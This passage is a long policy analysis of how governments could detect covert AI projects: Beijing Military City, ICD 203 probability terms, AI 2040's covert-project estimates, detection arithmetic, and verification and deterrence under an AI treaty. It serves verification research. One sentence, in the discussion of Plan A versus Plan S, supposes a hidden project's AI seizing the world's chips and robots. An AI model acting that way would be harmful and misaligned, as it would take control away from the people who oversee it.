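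American officials think the complex will be a wartime command centre. A former intelligence official quoted in Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* expected it to replace the Cold War bunkers in the nearby Western Hills. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposes in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it might also hide a very large AI data centre. He argues that the site's official purpose would justify the guards, that the construction is partly hidden from satellites, and that a nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. He also thinks training works best on one large campus, because distance between sites slows it down.

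Webster concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He then adds that a Chinese government committed to a covert AGI programme would of course try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but it means only that his review was a weak test. (The picture of excavators that accompanies the article isn't evidence either. Its caption says that ChatGPT generated it.)

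Almost everything observed at the site would be just as likely if it were only a command centre. Nuclear bunkers need deep excavation, guards and a ban on photography too, so the likelihood ratio of these observations is close to 1. The site's size is also weak evidence. Webster compares its 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres is 4 million square feet, the floor area Meta announced for the buildings, so he seems to be comparing land with floor space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Mark Zuckerberg described the same project, Hyperion, as covering almost as much land as Manhattan, which has nearly ten times the area of the Beijing site.

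The prior for one particular place is also much lower than the prior for a whole country. Suppose that there were a 20% chance that China had a secret AI project of this kind, and that 50 secure sites could hold it equally well. Each site would then have a prior of 0.4%. Observations with a likelihood ratio near 1 would barely change that. If Webster's review had even a 20% chance of noticing a real data centre, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 0.3%. The number of sites is a guess, but any reasonable number gives a small probability.

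The idea can still be tested if the tests are chosen in advance. Webster writes of training on hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips, and 300,000 H100e would need about 400 megawatts. A bunker complex has its own generators and substations, but it is hard to see why it would need 400 megawatts. If the finished site had a power supply of only a few tens of megawatts, that would be strong evidence against a data centre on the scale he describes.

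Another test is whether the lake freezes in winter, as lakes around Beijing do. Open water loses roughly 30 watts per square metre for each degree above its natural temperature, so 100 megawatts of heat would warm a square kilometre of lake by about 3°C, and 400 megawatts by about 13°C. A lake that carried away this much heat would probably have open water in January, which an ordinary satellite could photograph. If the lake froze normally every year once the site was in use, it would not be cooling a large cluster, although the operators might be using cooling towers instead.

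In an Arabic report of May 2026, Al Jazeera compared Planet satellite images and found that concrete structures and roofs had advanced between January and April, while the number of cranes had fallen. It took the change as a possible sign that some of the work was nearly finished. Power and cooling equipment usually goes in at about this stage, so observers will soon have more evidence. If they find no such equipment, that would not rule out a small cluster in the basement, and someone could still defend the idea on that basis. But they would then be claiming a smaller project, which would have much less reason to use this site instead of an ordinary warehouse.

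### Putting the judgement into words

Intelligence agencies usually express probabilities in words, which can hide large disagreements. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the founders of analysis at the CIA, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80%.

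Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in all the American intelligence agencies, now ties the words analysts use for probability to numbers. The agencies adopted it in 2007 after the intelligence failure over Iraq and revised it in 2015.

| Terms in the directive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
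| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These bands are too coarse for the low probabilities involved in assessing a hidden project. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting a project finds nothing, priors of 5% and 20% fall to 1.0% and 4.8%. An analyst would describe both as "almost no chance", though one is nearly five times the other. Multiplying the miss probabilities of five independent methods gives 0.8%, which is below the lowest band.

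The directive separates confidence from probability. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might write that a project above 30,000 H100e is very unlikely, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because nobody knows how well the state can keep its insiders quiet. Low confidence does not raise or lower a 5% estimate, but it does mean that one good report could change the estimate a great deal.

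Confidence should also be low if the answer depends on an untested assumption, such as that the methods fail independently. Allison and Herzog draw a related distinction between chance in the world and ignorance of how the world works, and they think fast-moving technology mainly increases the ignorance. More satellite passes can reduce the role of chance in a search, but they do little to show how good a state's secrecy is.

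Other parts of the directive guard against claims that no evidence could disprove. Analysts must separate what they know from what they assume, consider alternative explanations, and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their judgement. For Beijing Military City, they would have to state the expected power supply before the next satellite images arrived.

### What analysts' track record can show

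In a study published in 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes tested the accuracy of 1,514 intelligence forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, which the researchers compared with what later happened.

The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 80%, for example, happened about 80% of the time. They also discriminated well, meaning that events that happened had usually received much higher probabilities than events that did not. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence. Analysts were right more often than their probabilities implied, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes found that a statistical adjustment moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100% removed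 much of this underconfidence.

Applying the same adjustment to a hidden project would be risky. It might lower a 5% chance to 2% based on forecasts about elections and ceasefires, whose outcomes became public, whereas analysts may never learn whether a judgement about a hidden project was right. Suppose they gave a 5% probability to each of 100 suspected projects, and two later came to light. The analysts were underconfident if those were the only two, but badly overconfident if another eighteen remained hidden, and the published record would look the same in both cases.

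Good average results can also hide poor results on a rare kind of question. If ten of the 1,514 forecasts had concerned secret programmes and the analysts had got all ten wrong, those errors would have made up less than 1% of the total. Such errors are also unlikely to be independent, because one successful deception, or one mistaken belief about a government's intentions, can distort every judgement about that state for years. A state with a hidden project is trying to mislead analysts, whereas few people try to mislead them about an election.

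Governments could learn more from exercises in which one team hides a computing cluster and another tries to find it and states how confident it is in its conclusion. Because the correct answer is known, repeating the exercise would test how well calibrated the analysts are when someone is trying to deceive them. The results would still depend on how well the hiding team could imitate the suspected state. An exercise lasting a few months also couldn't show whether thousands of insiders would keep a secret for ten years.

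## Estimates that depend on a scenario: the AI 2040 covert project figures

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, contains one of the few published attempts to put numbers on a hidden AI project. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, which describes year by year how the United States and China might agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, and delay it until 2040.

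AI 2040 presents its plan as a recommendation, not as a best guess about the future, but it does predict what would happen if governments carried out the plan. The figures for hidden projects are among these predictions, so they all assume that the agreement exists and mostly works.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through chipmakers' customer records, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. AI development continues there under a rising limit until it reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. It then pauses while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe. Alexander says the governments would trace 98.5% of existing chips, and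 a hidden project would have to run on the rest.

The detailed model is in a supplement called *Covert AI Projects*. The figures below come from the authors' replies to readers and from readers' quotations of the supplement. They come without the calculations, so an analyst can check whether they are consistent with each other but not how the authors reached them.

### From an attempt to a success

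A hidden project succeeds only if a state attempts one, diverts enough chips, avoids detection and makes progress fast enough to matter:

*chance of success = chance of an attempt × chance of diverting enough chips × chance of staying hidden × chance of fast enough progress*

Each chance after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

The published figures don't include the chance that a state starts a covert project. AI 2040, in a passage a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, says that a covert project must stay undetected and progress fast enough to win, and that the chance of this is "less than 10% in this particular scenario". This is the chance that a project succeeds if it already exists. AI 2040 concludes that a state would have no good reason to start one.

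Three readers in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion disagreed about whether the governments would cheat, and none of them gave a probability. One expected both governments to be too frightened of AI to cheat. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by secretly exceeding it. A third thought that states sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

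The supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins an equally competent diversion effort a year before the deal. The supplement gives the range as an 80% interval, which leaves a one in five chance that the true share is outside it. A reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and an author replied that this was before accounting for detection.

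In a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an author combines the remaining steps and estimates a chance of around 10% that a hidden project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040. TED-AI means AI that at least matches top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Licensed data centres would already have such systems by then, but monitoring would make it very hard to use them secretly for AI research. A state with its own copy could use it to work on superintelligence.

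### Checking the figures against one another

According to an author's reply in the launch discussion, the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses about half of it for AI research and development. The interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the 200 million is 0.2 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median of 1.5 million is 0.75%.

This median is surprisingly high. When the top of a range is 14 times the bottom, the median is often the same multiple above the bottom as it is below the top, which here would be about 0.37%, or 750,000 H100e. The percentages may apply to a larger total than the January one, because they refer to the start of the deal, which could be late in 2029. The world's stock would have to slightly more than double every year to grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later. At that rate it would reach about 400 million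 by the end of 2029, and 0.37% of that is 1.5 million. If this explanation is right, the interval is 0.4 to 5.6 million H100e, and the largest plausible hidden project is twice as big as the January total suggests.

The scenario also has a branch in which China attempts a hidden project at a site under a hydroelectric dam. AI 2040 assumes that this project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median, so the chance of success it gives for that branch may not apply to a project of median size.

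Two other public statements are rougher versions of the same estimate. Alexander's figure, that 1.5% of chips are untraced, would be 3 million H100e out of 200 million, just above the top of the interval. This 1.5% is easy to confuse with the median of 1.5 million H100e. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that about 99% of AI computing power is in data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1% would be 2 million H100e.

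A hidden project of 1.5 million H100e would use 0.75% of the world's AI computing power in 2029, but a larger share of China's. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total. If that were still true in 2029, China would have 25 million H100e, and the project would take 6% of them. Inspectors who compared China's declaration with its purchases and production would therefore be looking for a gap of 6%.

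All these figures are for specialised AI chips. A state could try to combine large numbers of weaker chips, but Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that this works badly. He writes that the largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

### What a small share of the world's chips could do

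By the arithmetic in the first section, 500,000 H100e could complete 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 17 times the 10²⁶ FLOP in that section's example run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes that 27 million H100e complete 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which is about three times as much computation per chip. At that rate, the hidden project could complete nearly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

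The project could therefore train a very large model. But to get ahead of what the agreement allows, it would also have to discover new methods. That requires chips to run many experiments and any AI systems that help with the research. In the scenario, the world's AI developers have about 100 million H100e for this work, 200 times as much as the hidden project.

One reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. Without an agreement, AI 2040 forecasts superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause takes full effect. In the branch, as this reader interpreted it, the hidden project doesn't reach TED-AI until about 2043 and superintelligence until 2044. An author answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

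The answer is reasonable, but it doesn't say how much slower a project becomes as its computing power falls. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with a 200th as much would need 200 years to do one year of work. To finish in about 14, it only has to slow down by the square root of the difference, since the square root of 200 is about 14. This rule is fitted to a single date and isn't the authors' own model, but it gives a rough idea of how much the project's size matters:

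| Hidden computing power | Share of 200 million | Years to superintelligence | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | 22 | 3% |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 14 | 11% |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 8 | 28% |
| 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | 6 | 40% |

The last column uses the median time from start to first suspicion for the concealed weapons programmes described earlier, which was four and a half years, and assumes a constant rate of detection. It overstates the large projects' chance of staying hidden, because they would be easier to find than the small ones.

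For a project of 500,000 H100e, the table agrees fairly well with AI 2040's figure of under 10%, but it doesn't for the median project. On the square-root rule, the median project, with 1.5 million H100e, would succeed in about 2038, two years before the plan ends. To keep its chance of staying hidden that long below 10%, the other side would have to detect such projects nearly twice as fast as intelligence agencies came to suspect the weapons programmes. That may be realistic for a site drawing hundreds of megawatts, but it is an assumption that isn't stated with the public figures.

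Size may also matter less than the rule suggests. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that even a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade. If so, six times as many chips as the project in the branch has would shorten the work by less than a third. How much additional chips speed up research may be the most useful single number to extract from the model, because it determines whether a median project is a serious danger before 2040.

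A project lasting more than a decade would also wear out its chips. A reader pointed out that most chips probably fail within about five years of use. If half failed every five years, only about a seventh would still work after 14 years. The state would have to keep diverting new chips while inspectors watched every factory, which is a good reason to expect small projects to fail.

How much a hidden project can achieve also depends on the AI and hardware everyone else has. AI 2040 compares Plan A with Plan S, under which governments shut down AI development. One of its authors argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because the rest of the world would have far better AI. Under Plan S, it might make a great deal of progress while others made none. A critic replied that Plan A could be more vulnerable, since a hidden project that built a smarter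 AI could use it to seize some of the world's enormous legal stock of chips and robots.

### The conditions behind the estimate

The most important condition is that the United States carries out the plan competently. Alexander says America is wise in this scenario by stipulation, whereas its rivals have to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan needs a president who can quickly compel the AI companies, reorganise their data centres, negotiate mutual inspections and bind the country to an international regime for a decade.

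Recent chip smuggling suggests how much this condition matters. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the top of the AI 2040 interval. The comparison is loose, because China had not agreed to those export controls and no inspectors were counting its chips. Still, 3% of 200 million is 6 million H100e, and under the square-root rule a project of that size would need only about four years.

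An analyst who is unsure whether the United States will perform well, as the scenario assumes, should average over both possibilities. Suppose a hidden project has an 8% chance of success if the United States performs well and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and the analyst gives good performance a probability of 60%. The overall chance of success is then about 17%, and most of it comes from the case where the United States doesn't perform well, which the scenario leaves out.

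Assuming a competent Chinese effort, by contrast, raises the estimated chance of success, because a clumsy effort would collect fewer chips or leave clearer evidence. If only half of all attempts were competent, and the others had a 1% chance of success, an 8% estimate would fall to 4.5%.

The one-year head start has a moderate effect. Because the world's stock of chips roughly doubles each year, about half of all chips will be less than a year old when the deal begins. A state that diverted the same share of new chips for two years instead of one would get about 50% more chips. With only three months' warning of the deal, it would get about a third as many as with a year. These figures cover only the number of chips. An earlier start would also give the state more time to prepare a site.

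The interval describes what China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, so it includes cases in which American analysts are almost sure that something is wrong. Suppose that a diversion of 1.5 million H100e would produce unambiguous evidence 20% of the time and at least strong suspicion 60% of the time. The chance of missing it would be 80% if detection requires unambiguous evidence, but 40% if strong suspicion is enough. A government willing to act on strong suspicion would therefore halve its risk of missing such a diversion, though it would also accuse some innocent states.

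The estimate also depends on when the agreement begins. One author wrote that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started after AI had taken over much of AI research, because a project could then begin with systems already close to the goal. In the scenario, governments act about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and the author would prefer them to act sooner.

The agreement also has to last. In the comment that gives the 10% figure, the author estimates a chance of about 50% that the agreement will have dissolved or weakened by 2040. States could then build openly, and the estimate for hidden projects would be of little use in predicting what happens.

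Even if all these conditions held, the chance that a project succeeds is not the chance that one exists. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of starting a hidden project, and a project has a 60% chance of staying hidden for three years and an 8% chance of eventually succeeding. The chance of a successful project is only 2.4%. But if three years pass without a detection and false alarms are negligible, the chance that a project exists is

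*0.30 × 0.60 ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 20%*

A government would be wrong to read "under 10%" as the probability of a hidden Chinese project. The figure estimates something else, and in this example it would understate that probability by at least half.

### Why the steps cannot be estimated separately

A project's size affects both its chance of being found and its chance of success. Suppose that hidden projects come in three sizes:

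| Size of project | Share of all projects | Chance of detection | Share of undetected projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 50% | 20% | 69% |
| 500,000 H100e | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| 1.5 million H100e | 20% | 85% | 5% |

Before the search, the average project has 500,000 H100e. The search misses 58% of projects, and most of those it misses are small. The average size among them is

*(0.40 × 100,000 + 0.15 × 500,000 + 0.03 × 1,500,000) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 276,000*

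where each weight is the share of all projects that are of that size and go undetected. An analyst who estimated the amount of diversion first, and then assumed that an undetected project was of average size, would overestimate its computing power by about 80%.

The error carries over to the chance of success. Suppose that an undetected project has a 1% chance of success if it is small, 10% if it is medium-sized and 50% if it is large. Weighting these by the original shares gives an average of 13.5%. Multiplying that by the 58% chance of escaping detection gives 7.8%. But the large projects, which contribute most of the 13.5%, are the ones that the search usually finds. Following each size through separately gives

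*0.40 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 3.4%*

Multiplying the averages therefore more than doubles the apparent risk.

This selection effect may be why the authors gave the project in the branch 500,000 H100e when their median before detection was 1.5 million, though there is no explanation in the reply that mentions the smaller figure. If so, it would be a mistake to combine the median size with the branch's chance of staying hidden.

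Other connections between the steps make multiplication understate the risk. A state with excellent secrecy is better both at diverting chips and at hiding them afterwards, which is the kind of common-cause failure described in the previous section. Suppose half of all states have a 60% chance of succeeding at each of these two steps and the other half have a 20% chance. The average is 40% for each step, and multiplying the averages gives 16%. The correct chance of succeeding at both steps is the average of 36% and 4%, or 20%.

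Because the two effects work in opposite directions, an analyst can't multiply the averages and then adjust the result up or down. It is safer to simulate whole projects, giving each a size, a level of secrecy and a rate of progress, and count how many succeed before anyone finds them.

### Published algorithms would reach the hidden project

Under Plan A, AI companies have to publish their research. AI 2040 acknowledges that if someone discovered a fundamentally new approach to AI, it would go straight to any hidden project, and nobody could reverse this.

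AI 2040 proposes that licensed companies improve mainly by using more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. Regulators would also steer research towards advances that are difficult to transfer, such as large collections of training tasks or methods that work only at great scale. A new model design, by contrast, is easy to copy from a paper. Another hope was that companies would look less hard for new algorithms if they could not keep them secret. But according to a participant in the launch discussion, Dean accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

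A critic thought that regulation would probably not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because he doubted that regulators would act in time. In his imagined example, an Indian company publishes too few details of a new training method. American officials are busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish, and European and American companies have copied the method by the time the officials take up the matter.

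Under the square-root rule, the hidden project's timeline depends heavily on how much regulators slow improvements in published methods. If those methods let each chip do four times as much useful research, the project in the branch would need seven years instead of 14. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues measured, a fourfold gain takes 16 months. It would take less than three years if regulators slowed progress by a factor of two, but over 13 years if they slowed it by a factor of ten, which would be too late to matter for the project.

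Some readers wanted AI research to be secret instead. One proposed limiting access to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials permanently stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would still know about any dangerous discovery, and either could use it in a hidden project. An author added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Secrecy might keep new methods from a third country, but it would do little to prevent a hidden project by the United States or China, the two countries most capable of running one.

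A separate proposal is to limit chips instead of algorithms. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the project's list of open research questions, reports Tom Davidson's worry that Plan A creates "dry tinder", a huge stock of legal chips that companies could turn to dangerous research if the rules collapsed. The list also describes limits on computing power as easier to enforce. In the discussion of hidden projects, however, the reply was that such projects make Plan A's approach look better, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to them.

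That reply covers methods that other people discover and publish, but not a discovery by the hidden team itself. One reader noted that, on a common estimate, a human brain does about as much computation per second as a single H100. If a team found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million H100e would be more than enough. Nobody knows how likely this is, and an estimate based on how current AI systems improve with more computing power can't include it. Research on a handful of chips is also the kind that detection is most likely to miss, as described earlier.

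### Cheating might pay even if it fails

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disputed its claim that a hidden project would not be worth starting. He argued that China would benefit from signing the agreement and cheating, whatever happened to the project, because the agreement would slow America down. He therefore thought this outcome was much more likely than 10%.

The objection mixes up two probabilities, because the authors' figure is the chance that a hidden project would win and not the chance that China would try. It also gives China a reason to sign but not a reason to cheat, since an honest China would get the same American slowdown. What a hidden project adds is a small chance of winning and a larger chance of being caught:

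*value of cheating = chance of success × gain from success − chance of detection × cost of detection*

If a covert project has an 8% chance of success and a 70% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain from success is more than about nine times the loss from being caught. A leader who believed that superintelligence would permanently decide the balance of power might well think the gain was that large. A leader might well think so too if detection would only end an agreement that the state expected to fail anyway. A low chance of success therefore does not by itself show that a state would not try, and the conclusion in AI 2040 also depends on deterrence.

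### Confidence that rests on future tools

A reader asked whether the United States would have used up all of its lead by the end of the pause. An author replied that it would not, because by 2040 in the scenario observers would be very confident that no hidden project existed. The author attributed this confidence mainly to lie detectors and ways of verifying AI work without exposing private information. The author also thought, with less certainty, that a project of 500,000 H100e would very probably be detected even without these tools.

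Neither tool exists in the form the scenario needs. In the same discussion, an author put the chance of reliable lie detectors at about two thirds in a world that had paused AI at the level of top human experts, and said that the case for Plan A doesn't depend on them. The plan might well be worth following without lie detectors, but confidence that there is no hidden project would be lower. For example, if the probability of a hidden project in 2040 would be 1% with lie detectors and 10% without them, a two-thirds chance of having them makes today's estimate 4%.

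Alexander expects the technology for monitoring declared data centres to take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is less optimistic, noting that many essential systems do not yet exist, according to the project's own assessment of verification. A reader quoted a target from the plan of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of computing power. Even if inspectors met that target, the remaining 0.1% of 200 million H100e would be 200,000 H100e, which is the bottom of the AI 2040 range for a hidden project.

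### Disagreement among the authors

*Suggestions For Further Work* calls the model behind these figures the AI Futures Project team's current best guess, but says that many members had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing and that substantial uncertainty remains. It also says that more work could improve the analysis significantly.

The 80% interval for diversion reflects some of this uncertainty. The figure of under 10% for success does not, because it is a single limit with no range. An average of 9%, for example, could come from a team that all said 9%, or from one where half said 2% and half said 16%. If the team is divided, finding the assumption responsible, whether about secrecy, algorithms or American competence, would be more useful than refining the average.

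## Deciding how much doubt is tolerable and when to act

No search can completely rule out a hidden project, so a government that signs an agreement has to decide how large a chance of one it will accept. It also has to decide how much evidence would justify accusing a rival or taking harsher action. Analysts can estimate the probabilities, but they can't settle either decision on technical grounds.

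### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and both sides knew that inspectors could also spy. No expert had derived either number from a seismograph, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

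Suppose a country had 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret nuclear tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Better instruments would raise both figures by shortening the list of unexplained tremors. Experts could calculate these chances, but they could not determine from technical evidence alone whether 28% was enough, because that depended on how much a country would gain from five tests and on what would happen without a treaty.

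Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Negotiators would have to settle how large an undeclared training run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. In the test-ban debate, opponents correctly argued that an explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker signal, but they also assumed that an evader would find the right rock, contain the explosion and leave no other trace. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen if the evader got caught. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. Some of their objections will be correct, so negotiators need to ask how likely and how costly each evasion is. A data centre on the seabed, for example, is possible but would probably not be a state's first choice.

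### Finding a violation in time

American officials set their standard as "adequate" verification in the 1970s and "effective" verification under Ronald Reagan. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 the secretary of state added that it should reveal patterns of smaller violations.

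This standard accepts that some violations will go unnoticed and that even a serious one may stay hidden for a while. Baker applied similar reasoning to Russia's banned missile. The standard is harder to meet for AI. Daley argues that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

The time a government needs to respond therefore matters as much as the time it needs to detect. Suppose a hidden project takes 24 months to build and 10 months to train its model, and faces a constant detection rate of 0.3 a year. The chance of finding it before it finishes is 57%. If the government needs six months to respond, it must find the project within 28 months, and the chance of doing so is 50%. If it needs 18 months, the chance is 33%. A government can thus improve its chance of finding a project in time without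 adding satellites, by agreeing with its allies beforehand on how to respond. Some preparations would backfire, however, because a laboratory kept ready to resume forbidden research would look much like a hidden project to the other side's inspectors.

How much doubt a government can tolerate also depends on the risk it would face without an agreement. Suppose it thinks its rival would have a 40% chance of winning an open race. Under an agreement, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival would run a hidden project, and an 8% chance that such a project would succeed. The rival's chance of winning in secret is then 1.6%. A defeat under the agreement might be worse, because the honest side would have slowed its own work and could be less able to recover. Even if it were ten times as bad, the agreement would still be safer on these numbers. A government that considers only the 20% chance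 of a hidden project could reject an agreement that would greatly reduce its risk.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley thinks better monitoring can make it harder for states to agree. To judge whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The same data can show how fast a state could mobilise its computers in a crisis, where its bottlenecks lie and which buildings do military work. Better software will extract more from the data, including data recorded years earlier. The inspected state has to allow for this, so it hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics within the other state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose still more secrets.

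Daley builds on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is rare, and by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector has to enter a plant to find out whether its fermenter is producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI cluster is large, like a silo field, and uses a great deal of power, but as with a fermenter, the work inside may be commercial, secret, forbidden or all of these.

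The argument is strongest for inspections of declared data centres and military bases, where an inspector sees a great deal besides the evidence he came for. It is weaker for counting new chips at a foreign factory, which reveals little about how any state uses them. A verifier could escape part of the loop by relying more on methods like chip counting.

For the rest, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitor collected and kept. The network taps described earlier, which give a verifier only hashes, are an attempt at this. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test the alleged evasions jointly,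 under assumptions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent repetition, so that opponents could not revive the same technical worry each time a deal was close. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, though AI negotiators would have much less time. Daley expects his remedies to slow the loop but not break it.

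Another option is to demand less certainty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They observe that the graver a technology's consequences, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst case, and that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can then lead them into costly decisions. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built up their own forces. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

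A government that holds to a worst-case standard can also never sign an agreement, because some evasion always remains possible. People who apply this standard to an agreement often forget to apply it to the absence of one, where the worst case is an open race with no inspectors. A mistake about superintelligence might be impossible to undo, whereas the United States could recover from a mistaken belief about missiles. That difference justifies giving a 2% risk great weight, but not treating it as a certainty, which is roughly what happened over Iraq in 2002.

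MIRI has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. One objection is that China would sign it and then cheat undetected. In reply, a member of MIRI's technical governance team treats verification and enforcement as separate questions. On verification, he concedes that some chips would go undetected. He guesses the number at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents, but says that nobody knows. It should shrink as chips wear out. A hidden project would also need talent. He guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate, and monitoring 500 known people would be much easier than monitoring an industry.

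The argument about enforcement depends on what leaders believe. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would accept inspections that now look intolerable and spend billions on improving them. It would also threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure it could not inspect, which the author calls "verification at gunpoint". This would break Daley's loop, because states frightened enough will give up their secrets. Fear would also reduce the temptation to cheat, because a government would gain nothing by secretly building a system it expected to kill everyone.

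All of this depends on political will, which MIRI admits does not exist today. A state that feared AI less than its rival did would still be tempted to cheat, and would comply only if it believed the threat. The guess about chips is not very comforting either. By the arithmetic in the first section, even 10,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 300 days, and the hidden project in the AI 2040 scenario has 500,000. Watching a few hundred people works only while humans do the research, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

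MIRI's author also raises the possibility of a supervised "shadow" project, limited to the number of chips a hidden project might have, to learn what such a project could achieve. This would help a government judge how much doubt it could tolerate. The author is undecided about the idea because the shadow project might itself build something dangerous.

### When cheating is unattractive

A government can tolerate more doubt if its rival has little reason to cheat. Suppose a hidden project has a probability *d* of detection. If nobody detects it, the state can expect a gain *G*, averaged over the projects that succeed and those that fail. If somebody does, the state loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. Cheating is unattractive when the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain:

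*d × P > (1 − d) × G*

The penalty needs to be only a quarter as large as the gain if the chance of detection is 80%, but four times as large if the chance is 20%.

The state also has to believe in the penalty. If it thinks there is only a probability *c* that the others would impose one, *P* becomes *c × P*. Solving for *d* gives the detection probability needed for deterrence:

| Gain compared with penalty | Penalty certain | Penalty 50% likely | Penalty 10% likely |
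|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 times as large | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Deterrence is achievable in the upper rows. In the lowest row, which covers leaders who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive and lasting advantage, it requires more than any method described so far could deliver. These leaders would also discount the penalty, because they would expect that advantage to put their state beyond punishment.

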